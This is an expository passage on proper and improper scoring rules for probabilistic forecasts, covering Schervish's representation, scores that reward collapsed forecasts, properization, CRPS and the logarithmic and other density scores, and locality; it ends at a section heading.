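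### Scores as mixtures of decisions

In 1989, Mark Schervish represented scores for yes-or-no events in terms of decisions, such as whether a gardener should cover her plants against frost. Her loss is θ if she covers them needlessly and 1 − θ if frost kills them uncovered, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the losses are scaled to add up to 1. If she believes the chance of frost is q, her expected loss is q(1 − θ) if she leaves the plants uncovered and (1 − q)θ if she covers them, so covering them has the lower expected loss whenever q is above θ. For the gardener who acts at a 10% chance of frost, θ is 0.1, which means she would lose nine times as much from a missed frost as from a false alarm.

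Now score a forecaster by what her report costs this gardener. The penalty is 1 − θ if p was below θ and there was a frost, θ if p was above θ and there was none, and zero otherwise (apart from ties). Like the zero-one score, this elementary score is proper but not strictly proper. Schervish's theorem gives the formula for combining elementary scores into any other proper score for a yes-or-no event. If w(θ) is the weight on the decision with threshold θ, then

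S(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − θ) w(θ) dθ, with θ running from p to 1

S(p, 0) = ∫ θ w(θ) dθ, with θ running from 0 to p.

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − p)² and p², the Brier score. The weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)) turns the integrands into 1/θ and 1/(1 − θ), which gives −ln p and −ln(1 − p), the logarithmic score. A point mass of 2 at θ = ½ gives the zero-one score. The constant 2 only sets the scale, and Dimitriadis and colleagues build it into the elementary scores, so their weight for Brier is 1. They also plot a forecaster's average elementary score against θ and call the result a Murphy curve. With their scaling, the curve's height at θ = ½ is the misclassification rate and the area under it is the average Brier score.

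The proof is short if the score is smooth. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives it for accuracy measures, which philosophers use to judge degrees of belief and which are scoring rules under another name. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who believes t can't gain by moving her report slightly away from t. The slopes of the two penalties must therefore balance there:

t S′(t, 1) + (1 − t) S′(t, 0) = 0.

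It follows that S′(t, 0)/t and −S′(t, 1)/(1 − t) are equal, and we write w(t) for their common value. Then S′(t, 0) = t w(t) and S′(t, 1) = −(1 − t) w(t), and integrating these gives Schervish's formulas. The slope of the curve H at t is S(t, 1) − S(t, 0), so H″(t) = −w(t). The weight is therefore largest where the curve bends most sharply. The tent bends only at its peak, where its slope drops from 1 to −1, and that drop of 2 is the lump of weight in the zero-one score.

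Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 technical report has inconsistent signs in its passage on yes-or-no events. The report treats scores as rewards, so its entropy functions should be convex and the weight should be the second derivative. The passage instead gives the weight as minus the second derivative and the Brier entropy as 2p(1 − p), which is concave. Both would be right for penalties. But the passage also gives the logarithmic entropy as p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is right for rewards and would make the weight negative under the stated formula.

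The table lists the results for a yes-or-no event. It also includes the spherical score, whose penalty is −p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) if the event happens and −(1 − p)/√(p² + (1 − p)²) if it doesn't.

| Score | Entropy at belief q | Weight at threshold q | Price of reporting 100% when believing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | q(1 − q) | 2 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic | −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) | 1/(q(1 − q)) | infinite |
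| Spherical | −√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 1/(q² + (1 − q)²)^(3/2) | 0.06 |
| Zero-one | the smaller of q and 1 − q | a lump of 2 at ½, none elsewhere | 0 |

The spherical score gives nearly three times as much weight to a threshold of 50% as to one near 0% or 100%, whereas the logarithmic score gives more weight to the extremes.

Schervish's weights also show where the price of a misreport comes from. If a forecaster believes q and reports a higher p, her report changes only the decisions with thresholds between q and p. At each such threshold the decision-maker acts when she shouldn't, and her expected loss from that is θ − q. Adding up the losses gives

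d(p, q) = ∫ (θ − q) w(θ) dθ, with θ running from q to p.

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 100% has an expected penalty of 2 × 0.3²/2 = 0.09, as before. For a small misreport, the expected penalty is roughly ½ w(q)(p − q)². Under the logarithmic score, that is 2(p − q)² near a belief of 50% and about 50(p − q)² near 99%.

Strict propriety therefore needs some weight on every interval of thresholds, however short. Suppose a score has weight everywhere except between 60% and 80%. A forecaster who believes 70% could report anything in that range without changing their expected score, because the report would only affect decisions at thresholds that have no weight. If a score has no weight above 90%, anyone who believes 90% or more can claim certainty without lowering their expected score. Merkle and Steyvers describe a milder case, a "practically non-strict" rule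 with some weight everywhere but very little over much of the range.

On this view, choosing a proper score means stating which decisions matter. Levinstein, a philosopher, considers someone who doesn't yet know which decisions her belief will guide. If she averages her expected losses over the decisions she might face, the result is a proper scoring rule. A user who knows more can choose the weights to match. Dimitriadis and colleagues point to a family of scores, introduced by Buja and colleagues in 2005, whose weights follow a beta density, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1. The family includes the Brier and logarithmic scores, but a user like the gardener could instead concentrate the weight around 10% while still giving every interval some weight.

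### An improper score with a concave entropy

The theorem requires H to be concave and the score to be tangent to it, and the second condition is easy to forget. Under the absolute error |p − y|, if a forecaster honestly reports her belief q, her penalty is 1 − q with probability q and q with probability 1 − q, so her expected penalty is 2q(1 − q). This function is strictly concave, and it is also the entropy of Brier's original two-category score, which is strictly proper. Yet the absolute error is improper, as the rain example showed. Brehmer and Gneiting credit this observation to Parry's *Linear scoring rules for probabilistic binary classification* (2016) and use it to warn that a concave entropy does not establish propriety.

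Under the absolute error, the line for a report p runs from p at q = 0 to 1 − p at q = 1. Its slope is 1 − 2p, half that of the tangent to 2q(1 − q) at p, so the line crosses the curve at q = p (except when p is exactly ½). The line for a report of 70% is below the curve for every belief between 50% and 70%. At a belief of 60%, the curve has height 0.48 and the line has height 0.46, so a forecaster who believes 60% gains by saying 70%. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that a differentiable entropy belongs to exactly one proper score. The curve 2q(1 − q) belongs to Brier's, so any other score with that entropy must be improper.

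Either half of the absolute error can be part of a proper score if it is paired with a different penalty for the other outcome. Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, proves that any penalty for an event that happens can be part of a proper score, as long as it is finite for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and never rises as the stated probability p rises. That choice determines the penalty for an event that doesn't happen, up to a constant and some freedom at p = 1. If the penalty when it rains is 1 − p, the balance of slopes requires the penalty when it stays dry to be −ln(1 − p) − p, where the absolute error has p. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% then does best by reporting 70%, and if she reports 100% her expected penalty is infinite.

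## Scores that reward a collapsed forecast

Absolute error rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty about rain, and several scores for temperatures and other quantities reward certainty for the same reason. Each is an average over values drawn from the forecast, so a forecaster can always do at least as well by replacing those draws with the single best value.

### Why scoring by draws rewards collapse

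Suppose a scorer draws a value x at random from the forecast P and compares it with the outcome y using some loss L(x, y). The score is the average loss over all the values she might have drawn:

S(P, y) = E_P L(X, y).

A forecaster who believes Q can work out the loss she expects from any single value x, which is ℓ(x) = E_Q L(x, Y). Her expected penalty for reporting P is the average of these losses over the draws:

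S(P, Q) = E_P ℓ(X).

An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. So if x* is the value with the smallest expected loss, S(P, Q) ≥ ℓ(x*) for every report P. A report that puts all its probability on x* has an expected penalty of exactly ℓ(x*), so no report can do better. The honest report does equally well only if all its probability is on values that tie with x* for the smallest expected loss.

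Choosing a cleverer loss doesn't help. Take a quantity with two possible values, a and b, and let q be the believed probability of a. For the honest report to be among the best at every q between 0 and 1, a and b must always have the same expected loss:

q[L(a, a) − L(b, a)] + (1 − q)[L(a, b) − L(b, b)] = 0.

This can hold for every q only if both brackets are zero, which means the loss doesn't depend on the draw. The score is then the same for every forecast. *Proper posterior prediction scores*, from the documentation of the statistical software package inlabru, describes such a score as technically proper but useless.

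For rain, the draw is "rain" with probability p, and the loss is 1 if the draw is wrong. The average loss is 1 − p if it rains and p if it stays dry, which is the absolute error |p − y|. A forecaster who believes q expects a penalty of

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p.

*Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) gives the same formula and notes that it is linear in both the belief and the report. If she believes 70%, the formula becomes 0.7 − 0.4p, which is 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 100%. In effect, the honest forecaster gets the same penalty as someone who announces "rain" at random on 70% of such days and is wrong 42% of the time. Someone who always announces "rain" is wrong only 30% of the time.

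Brehmer and Gneiting found this score in machine learning under two names, "mean absolute error" and "mean probability rate". Under the second name, the penalty is one minus the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and it extends to any number of categories. A forecaster who believes three categories have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% expects a penalty of 0.66 if she reports those probabilities, and 0.60 if she claims to be certain of the first category.

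### Distance from a draw

For temperature, a natural loss is the distance in degrees between the outcome and a value drawn from the forecast. If a forecaster believes N(0, 1) and reports it, the draw and the outcome are independent with variance 1 each, so their difference has variance 2 and an average size of 1.128 degrees. If she reports "exactly 0", only the outcome varies, and the average distance is 0.798. The best single value is a median of her belief, but she can gain from collapsing her forecast without finding it. Reporting "exactly 0.9 degrees" gives an average distance of 1.10, which is still lower than the honest report's.

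The same score can look quite different. Write P(x) for the probability that the forecast gives to values at or below x. Brehmer and Gneiting study the family

S_α(P, y) = ∫ |P(x) − 1{y ≤ x}|^α dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Setting α = 1 gives the mean distance between draw and outcome, a score that Müller and colleagues proposed in 2005 in this form. At each threshold x, the integrand treats "the temperature will be x or lower" as a yes-or-no event and penalises the forecast by its absolute error. The forecaster gains by rounding every such probability to 0 or 1, and the result is a point forecast at her median.

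With α = 2, the integrand is a Brier score and the integral is the CRPS, which is strictly proper. With any other exponent above 1, the forecaster does best at each threshold by raising the odds she believes to the power 1/(α − 1) and reporting the result. If she believes 80%, her odds are 4 to 1. With α = 1.5 she should report odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, and with α = 3 she should report 2 to 1, or 67%. As α falls from 2 to 1, the best report moves gradually from her honest forecast to a completely collapsed one. Raising α above 2 rewards her for reporting a vaguer forecast than she believes.

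### The predictive model choice criterion

If the loss is the squared distance, write μ and σ² for the mean and variance of the forecast and split X − y into (X − μ) + (μ − y). The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

E_P (X − y)² = (y − μ)² + σ².

Laud and Ibrahim, in *Predictive Model Selection*, proposed choosing between statistical models by this quantity, summed over the data. They imagined repeating the whole experiment and asked how far the replicate a model predicts would fall from the data already observed. They wrote that "good models will have small values" and pointed out that the criterion combines closeness to the data with the variability of the predictions. Gelfand and Ghosh proposed a closely related criterion in 1998. *Model choice* (1999) describes the aim of this approach as good prediction of a replicate, "tempered by fidelity to the observed values".

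The criterion looks sensible because it resembles the familiar decomposition of mean squared error into squared bias plus variance. As Lindgren explains, that reading assumes that the forecast is the true distribution. If outcomes come from Q instead, the expected score is

(variance of Q) + (mean of P − mean of Q)² + (variance of P).

The last term is the forecaster's own stated variance, and she can set it to zero. A forecaster who believes N(0, 1) expects a penalty of 2 if she reports that distribution, but only 1 if she says "exactly 0 degrees". If she says "exactly 0.9 degrees", she expects 1.81, which is still less than the penalty for reporting her true belief. Gneiting and Raftery pointed out that the criterion is not a proper score. They also warned against a tempting alternative to the CRPS that averages the squared differences between the outcome and the quantiles of the forecast.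 This is the same score, because a quantile at a randomly chosen level is a draw from the forecast.

Changing the weight on the variance doesn't help. In (y − μ)² + cσ², any positive c rewards a smaller stated variance and any negative c rewards a larger one. With c = 0, the score is the squared error of the mean, which ignores the spread. Gelfand and Ghosh's version multiplies the squared errors by k/(k + 1), where the user chooses k. Very large values of k give Laud and Ibrahim's criterion, as Piironen and Vehtari (2015) note in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*. With k = 0, only the variances remain, and the criterion picks the model with the narrowest predictions, however badly it fits.

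The criterion is less dangerous in the use that Laud and Ibrahim had in mind, because their models don't choose a variance freely. In a linear regression with their standard uninformative prior, the criterion reduces to

2(n − 1)/(n − k − 2) × (sum of squared residuals),

where n is the number of observations and k the number of coefficients. Each model's variance comes from its own residuals, so a model can get a low value only by fitting well, and the factor in front penalises extra coefficients. Laud and Ibrahim did see a risk of collapse with this prior. They warned users to leave out any model whose predictive distribution could concentrate on the observed data. Piironen and Vehtari have a different objection, which is that the criterion tests a model on the data used to fit it. A cross-validated version avoids this, but they found that its estimates vary a lot and can lead to overfitting.

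The criterion's impropriety matters most when models or forecasters can state their uncertainty independently of how well they fit. Suppose a temperature follows N(0, 1) and two models both predict a mean of 0, one with a fixed standard deviation of 1 and the other with 0.1. The criterion averages 2 for the correct model and 1.01 for the overconfident one, and lower is better.

### Probability near the outcome

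Another natural idea is to reward a forecast for the probability it gave to what happened. The linear score does this with the probability density p(y), and as a penalty it is −p(y), so its values are negative and lower is still better. A forecaster with believed density q expects

S(P, Q) = −∫ p(x) q(x) dx.

This expected loss is the average of −q(x) over draws x from the forecast, where q is her own density. She therefore does best by concentrating the forecast where q is highest. Gneiting and Raftery attribute this observation to Winkler in 1969.

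They also give a counterexample that involves no point forecast. The forecaster believes N(0, 1) but reports a uniform distribution between −ε and ε. The honest report has an expected score of −1/(2√π), or −0.282. The uniform report has density 1/(2ε) on its interval, so its expected score is minus the average height of the normal curve there. The curve is lowest at the ends of the interval, where its height is

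e^(−ε²/2)/√(2π).

If ε = √(ln 2), about 0.83, this height equals 1/(2√π) exactly. For any smaller ε it is higher, so the uniform report beats the honest one. The uniform report also wins for larger ε, up to about 1.56. At ε = 0.83, the forecaster assigns zero probability to temperatures that she expects to occur 40% of the time, yet she still improves her expected score. The logarithmic score would give her an infinite expected penalty for the same report. The inlabru documentation notes that the impropriety of the plain density might be surprising, since its logarithm is proper.

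Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger (1999), in *A Strategy for Verification of Weather Element Forecasts from an Ensemble Prediction*, proposed a version of this score for operational weather forecasting. Weather centres run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the score compares the resulting distribution with a single observation. For temperature, Wilson and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the runs, and the "probability score" was the probability it gave to the range within 1 degree of the observed value. They tried it on 108 days of European forecasts, interpolated to 23 Canadian weather stations.

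Wilson and colleagues counted it as an advantage that their score "encourages precise forecasting (small ensemble spread)", and added that it also penalises sharp forecasts that miss. The penalty is too small to stop forecasters gaining by collapsing their forecasts. If a forecaster who believes N(0, 1) reports "exactly 0", she misses by more than a degree on 32% of days and scores 0, but she scores the maximum of 1 on the other 68%. Her average is therefore 0.68, while the honest report averages 0.52. Wilson and colleagues noticed that their score was linear where the Brier score was quadratic, but they treated this only as an obstacle to comparing averages of the two. Wilson returned to propriety in a conference talk, *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts* (2008), and discussed linear scores separately from the proper ones. Gneiting and Raftery's experiment with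 pressure forecasts, described later, shows the practical effects of using improper scores.

The table gives the expected penalties when temperatures follow N(0, 1) and the forecaster reports N(0, s²). The logarithmic score is there for contrast.

| Score | s = 2 | s = 1 (honest) | s = ½ | s near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance of a draw | 1.784 | 1.128 | 0.892 | 0.798 |
| Squared distance of a draw | 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
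| Linear score | −0.178 | −0.282 | −0.357 | −0.399 |
| Probability score, within 1 degree | −0.345 | −0.520 | −0.629 | −0.683 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.74 | 1.42 | 2.23 | grows without limit |

The first four rows improve steadily from left to right. In each, the expected penalty depends only on the difference between a draw and the outcome, which has variance 1 + s². The forecaster can't change the 1, which comes from the weather, so she reduces s.

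### Averaging the log-likelihood over parameters

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, but averaging in the wrong place can spoil it. A Bayesian model has unknown parameters θ, and each value of θ gives its own density p(y | θ) for the outcome. The modeller holds a distribution ρ over θ, usually the posterior, and her predictive density is the average of p(y | θ) over ρ. The logarithmic score of her forecast is therefore

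−ln E_ρ p(y | θ).

It is often easier to take the logarithm for each θ first and average afterwards:

E_ρ [−ln p(y | θ)].

This second quantity is never smaller than the first, by Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms). It is also an average over draws of parameters, so the earlier argument applies with θ in place of x. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) proves that a distribution concentrated on the single best parameter value always minimises the expected value of this quantity. The forecast then loses whatever spread came from uncertainty about θ, but it doesn't become a single temperature, because p(y | θ) still has some spread.

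Suppose a model treats the temperature as normal with an unknown mean θ and a variance fixed at ½, while the temperature really follows N(0, 1). If ρ is N(0, ½), the two variances add up to give the correct predictive distribution, N(0, 1). Collapsing ρ to θ = 0 leaves N(0, ½), which is too narrow. The logarithmic score of the forecast worsens from 1.42 to 1.57, as it should, but the averaged version improves from 2.07 to 1.57.

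Masegosa argues that this affects ordinary Bayesian inference. The posterior minimises an upper bound on the averaged loss, and as data accumulate it concentrates on the best single parameter value. This does no harm if one parameter value describes the world correctly. If none does, the posterior still concentrates on the best one, even though a mixture of several may predict better, as in the temperature example.

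Variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior, trains on the averaged log-likelihood together with a term that keeps ρ close to the prior. That term prevents complete collapse on limited data. In *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors*, Procházka (2026) writes the objective as a penalty and splits it into the proper logarithmic scores of the forecasts, the prior term, and the sum of the gaps in Jensen's inequality. To a first approximation, each gap penalises variance in the prediction. In controlled experiments, the loss in logarithmic score was typically a few tenths for regression with normal noise. For counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, it ranged from a few units to tens, because the Poisson distribution has no separate variance parameter to account for the extra variation.

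Removing the gaps improves forecasts but changes what the distribution over parameters means. Procházka notes that its spread then represents leftover variation in the data instead of the modeller's uncertainty about the parameters. Someone who wants to know how precisely the data determine θ should still compute the posterior, but score her forecasts by the logarithm of the averaged density.

The inlabru documentation warns of the same problem with squared error. For counts with an uncertain Poisson rate λ, averaging (y − λ)² over the posterior gives the squared error of the posterior mean plus the posterior variance of λ, so an artificially small variance can produce a lower, and therefore better, score. Subtracting the variance leaves the squared error of the posterior mean, which is a proper score.

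### Scoring the best response to a report

Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general way to repair an improper score, which they call properization. For any belief P, let P* be the report with the lowest expected penalty, which is known as the Bayes act. Under an improper score, a forecaster who believes P may do better to report P* than P. The repair is for the scorer to work out P* from her report and score that instead:

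S*(P, y) = S(P*, y).

If she believes Q and reports P, then

S*(P, Q) = S(P*, Q) ≥ S(Q*, Q) = S*(Q, Q),

because Q* is by definition the best report for someone who believes Q. The new score is therefore proper. If the old score was already proper, one can take P* = P and nothing changes.

For absolute error on rain, P* is certainty of rain if p is at least 50% and certainty of a dry day otherwise. The repaired score is the zero-one score, on which classification accuracy is based. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a repaired score of 0.30 if she reports 70%, the same as she could expect under absolute error by claiming certainty of rain. For the predictive model choice criterion, P* is a point forecast at the mean, and the repaired score is the squared error (y − μ)².

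Neither result is strictly proper, and nor is the properized version of any score that averages over draws. If x_P is the best single value for someone who believes P, the properized score is S*(P, y) = L(x_P, y), so all forecasts with the same best value get the same score. Properization removes the reward for collapse in these cases, but the scorer now collapses the forecast herself, and the forecaster still gets no credit for reporting uncertainty.

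The repair can work better for the family S_α. When α is above 1, different beliefs have different best reports, so the repaired score keeps all the information in the forecast. Brehmer and Gneiting show that this score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean if α is at most 2, and for distributions on a bounded range if α is larger. With α = 1.5, the scorer turns a stated 80% into 94% before applying the formula, so the forecaster has no reason to exaggerate. *A new example for a proper scoring rule* (2019) builds on this family to construct another proper score.

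The Bayes act can be any kind of action, including one that isn't a forecast. The scorer takes any set of possible actions, finds the best one for the reported distribution and scores the forecast by the loss from that action. Brehmer and Gneiting credit this general construction to Grünwald and Dawid. The gardener's score for frost forecasts works this way, with covering the plants as one of the actions. The action can also be a single number. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) calls a score for single numbers consistent for the mean, the median or some other summary if stating that summary of one's belief gives the best expected score. Any such score becomes a proper score for full distributions when the scorer computes the summary from the reported distribution and scores that number.

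Properization fails when no best report exists. Under the linear score, a forecaster who believes the outcome follows N(0, 1) can bring her expected score as close as she likes to −0.399 by narrowing her density around 0. She can't reach −0.399, because any density puts some probability away from 0, where her believed density is lower. A point forecast at 0 is the limit, but it has no density, so the linear score can't evaluate it. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the probability score has the same problem if forecasts must have densities. If point forecasts are allowed, the probability score has a best report, which is a point forecast at the centre of the two-degree window the forecaster considers most likely. The repaired score then depends only on whether the outcome fell in that window.

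### Rewards for other misreports

Some improper scores reward wide forecasts instead of narrow ones. The squared error divided by the forecast's own variance, (y − μ)²/σ², averages 1 for an honest forecaster. If she doubles her standard deviation, it drops to 0.25, and if she multiplies it by ten, it drops to 0.01. There is again no best report, so properization fails unless someone sets a maximum variance. With a maximum, every forecaster scores best by reporting that variance, and the repaired score is equivalent to the ordinary squared error. Adding ln σ² to the ratio is a better repair because it penalizes extra spread. The result is the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which Lindgren also recommends in place of the model choice criterion.

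A score can also encourage a forecaster to exaggerate the probability of particular outcomes. Suppose a scorer cares most about frost and counts the Brier score nine times as heavily on frosty nights. A forecaster who believes the chance of frost is 10% does best to report 50%. More generally, Brehmer and Gneiting explain that if the scorer multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is the believed density multiplied by the same weight and rescaled. Under properization, the scorer does this reweighting, so the forecaster can report her belief.

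Allowing for measurement error can have a similar effect. In 2012, Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir modified the CRPS to compare the forecast with a blurred observation. Suppose a forecaster believes the true temperature follows N(0, 1) and the thermometer's errors have variance 0.25. She then expects the readings to follow N(0, 1.25), but the blurring adds the error a second time, so her best report is N(0, 1.5). Brehmer and Gneiting suggest that it may be better to leave the score unchanged and add the error to the forecast before scoring.

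Skewed beliefs cause further trouble. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of no rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of 5 mm, so that her mean is 2 mm and her variance is 6. Christensen and colleagues considered a trial score in 2014 that compares the stated variance with the squared error:

(σ² − (y − μ)²)².

Her honest report has an expected penalty of 6. If she instead reports a 50% chance of 5 mm, her stated mean is 2.5 and her stated variance is 6.25. The squared error then equals the stated variance whether it rains or not, so her penalty is always zero. Christensen and colleagues added a correction for skewness to fix this, and Brehmer and Gneiting identify the correction as properization. The corrected score also gives the honest report a penalty of zero.

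For the same rainfall forecast, absolute error measured from the forecast mean, |y − μ|, rewards collapse to a point. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median of the forecaster's belief, so she gains by reporting a distribution whose mean equals her median, which here is 0 mm. Her honest mean of 2 mm has an expected error of 2.4 mm, while a mean of 0 mm has an expected error of 2.0 mm. Since rainfall can't be negative, the only forecast with a mean of 0 mm is "certainly dry", which puts all the probability on 0 mm.

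Lindgren and the inlabru documentation both say this mistake is common in applied work. Lindgren thinks it is unlikely to be a major problem, because the mean and median are usually close. That is reasonable for temperature, where a normal distribution has the same mean and median, but less so for rainfall. Measuring the absolute error from the forecast median makes the score proper, though it still ignores the spread.

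## Strictly proper scores for continuous quantities

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) penalizes a forecaster for shrinking her spread to nothing, whereas the squared error of the mean and the absolute error from the median do not. Waghmare and Ziegel call it the most popular score for real-valued quantities in meteorology. It works for any kind of distribution, including a point forecast or a rainfall forecast that puts positive probability on exactly 0 mm.

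### Brier scores at every threshold

The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the events "the temperature will be x or lower" over all thresholds x:

CRPS(P, y) = ∫ (P(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where P(x) is again the forecast probability of x or lower, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if that event happens and 0 if it doesn't. As with rain, a forecaster who believes Q has an expected Brier score of Q(x)(1 − Q(x)) plus (P(x) − Q(x))² at each threshold. Integrating the second part gives the price of a misreport:

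d(P, Q) = ∫ (P(x) − Q(x))² dx.

This is zero only if P and Q are the same distribution. The integral of the first part is the entropy, which is finite if Q has a finite mean, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

For a point forecast the integral reduces to the distance between forecast and outcome. The CRPS is therefore in degrees, and Gneiting and Raftery recommend it as a direct way to compare point forecasts with probabilistic ones. They also give a formula for normal forecasts:

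CRPS(N(μ, σ²), y) = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of N(0, 1). The forecast N(0, 1) gets a penalty of 0.23 if the temperature is 0, 0.60 if it is 1 and 1.45 if it is 2. "Exactly 0" gets 0, 1 and 2. If temperatures do follow N(0, 1), the point forecast wins only when the temperature is within about 0.26 degrees of zero, roughly one day in five.

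### Distance minus half the spread

The same score has a second form. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, then

CRPS(P, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

E|X − y| is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. If this were the whole penalty, a forecaster would minimize it in expectation by putting all the probability on the median. The score subtracts half of E|X − X′|, the average distance between two draws, which measures the forecast's spread. A point forecast has no spread, so nothing is subtracted from its penalty.

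The credit has to be exactly half the average distance between two draws. Suppose a forecaster starts from her honest report and moves a tiny share of the probability to some value x. This changes the average distance between two draws by twice as much as it changes the average distance from a draw to the outcome, because either of the two draws could be the one that lands on x. Halving the distance between draws makes the two changes cancel, whichever x she picks.

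If temperatures follow N(0, 1) and she reports N(0, s²), her expected CRPS is

√(2/π) · √(1 + s²) − s/√π.

This is 0.798 if she gives a point forecast (s = 0), 0.564 if she reports honestly (s = 1) and 0.656 if she doubles the standard deviation (s = 2). She would do best to report s = 0.38 if the credit were a quarter instead of a half, and s = 1.60 if it were 0.6.

### Scores for densities

Like the logarithmic score, the quadratic and spherical scores are strictly proper scores for forecasts that have a density p. They correct the improper linear score, −p(y). Both use ∫ p(x)² dx, which is large when the density is narrow. The quadratic score, the counterpart of Brier's, adds it as a charge:

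−2p(y) + ∫ p(x)² dx.

The spherical score divides by its square root:

−p(y) / √(∫ p(x)² dx).

The table gives the expected penalties when temperatures follow N(0, 1).

| Reported s | CRPS | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.798 | grows without limit | grows without limit | near 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.745 | 48.6 | 2.03 | −0.236 |
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 2.23 | −0.149 | −0.475 |
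| 1 (honest) | 0.564 | 1.42 | −0.282 | −0.531 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 1.74 | −0.216 | −0.475 |
| 10 | 2.377 | 3.23 | −0.051 | −0.236 |

All four columns are lowest at s = 1, but their penalties for overconfidence differ greatly. Under the CRPS, the penalty for complete collapse is 0.234 degrees, which is the most that any report in this family can incur for being too narrow. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty has no upper limit. When the spread is too large, the CRPS penalty grows faster, in proportion to s, while the logarithmic penalty grows only with ln s. A standard deviation ten times too large incurs about the same logarithmic penalty as one 2.5 times too small. Under the CRPS, a forecaster whose standard deviation is more than 2√2 (about 2.8) times too large does worse than someone who gives no spread at all.

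### Asymmetric penalties

Du's example of two wrong forecasts, one twice as wide as the true distribution and one half as wide, fits a general pattern. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares forecasts that stretch or shrink the true distribution by the same factor. Under the CRPS, the stretched forecast always has the worse expected score, whatever the shape of the distribution. Under the quadratic score, the shrunken forecast has the worse expected score, and under the spherical score the two score equally in expectation.

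When N(0, 1) is true, the expected CRPS penalty for doubling the standard deviation is exactly twice the penalty for halving it (0.092 and 0.046 in the table). The CRPS divergence is symmetric, so reporting N(0, 4) when N(0, 1) is true has the same penalty as reporting N(0, 1) when N(0, 4) is true. The second report halves the standard deviation on a scale where every distance is twice as long, so its penalty is twice that of halving when N(0, 1) is true.

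Under the logarithmic score, whether the wider or the narrower forecast scores better depends on the distribution. The wider forecast scores better for normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions, and the narrower one scores better for the inverse gamma. The two score equally for the Cauchy distribution.

Buchweitz and colleagues found the same tendencies in real forecasts. They ranked ten leading forecasters of weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states under both scores. The four with the widest forecasts ranked on average two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked on average 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. They also took simulated summer temperature extremes from 30 climate models and corrected the means, so that only the spread was wrong. Where a model's spread was too wide, they made it too narrow by the same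 factor, and the average CRPS divergence improved for all 30 models. Where it was too narrow, they made it too wide by the same factor, and the average logarithmic divergence improved for all 30.

The CRPS doesn't encourage overconfidence in a forecaster who knows what she believes, because the honest report still scores better than both mistakes. The asymmetry matters when people use a score to choose between forecasts that are all wrong, as they usually do in practice. The asymmetry also depends on measuring errors by ratio. If the true standard deviation is 1 degree, reports of 0.5 and 1.5 are both off by half a degree, and the wider one gets the better CRPS (0.592 against 0.610).

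Units cause a related problem when we average scores over many tasks. Because the CRPS is in degrees, places with very variable weather count for more in the average than places with steady weather. Buchweitz and colleagues point out that a forecaster who skips the most variable tasks can get a better average CRPS than one who makes the same forecasts but skips none. The amount of logarithmic score a forecaster loses by misreporting doesn't depend on the units.

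### Locality

The logarithmic score ignores everything in the forecast except the density at the value that occurred. Scores with this property are called local. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that one should judge a scientist's conclusions only by the probability they gave to a small interval around the true value. He also proved that, under regularity conditions, every proper score of this kind has the form

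−c ln p(y) + f(y),

where c is a constant that isn't negative and f depends only on the outcome. Up to equivalence, then, the logarithmic score is the only useful one.

To see why, let s(u) be the penalty when the density at the outcome is u. A forecaster with believed density q can shift a little probability from near one value x to near another value x′. Honesty is her best policy only if the effects balance:

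q(x) s′(q(x)) = q(x′) s′(q(x′)).

Any two density values can occur together in some belief, so u s′(u) must be the same number for every u. Calling that number −c and integrating gives s(u) = −c ln u plus a constant. The theorem doesn't cover the quadratic and spherical scores because they contain integrals that depend on the density everywhere. It also doesn't apply when there are only two possible outcomes, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so other scores, such as the Brier score, are possible.

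People disagree about whether locality is desirable. Suppose a station records temperatures in whole degrees and the reading is 0. One forecaster gave 10% to 0 degrees and 90% to 1 degree, and another gave 10% to 0 degrees and 90% to 20 degrees. Both get a logarithmic score of 2.30, but their CRPS values are 0.81 and 16.2. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have wanted scores that give credit for near misses. Such credit makes sense for a gardener deciding whether to cover her plants, because a forecast that is one degree out will usually lead her to the right decision. There is less reason to give it when comparing two scientific theories by how well they predicted the data.

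Bernardo's theorem also leaves an opening for scores that use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, which in one dimension is

(ln p)″(y) + ½((ln p)′(y))².

Multiplying the density p by a constant doesn't change the score, so one can compute it without first normalising p to a total probability of 1. Waghmare and Ziegel describe using the score to fit machine learning models whose normalising constant requires too much computation.

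### Spikes on discrete values

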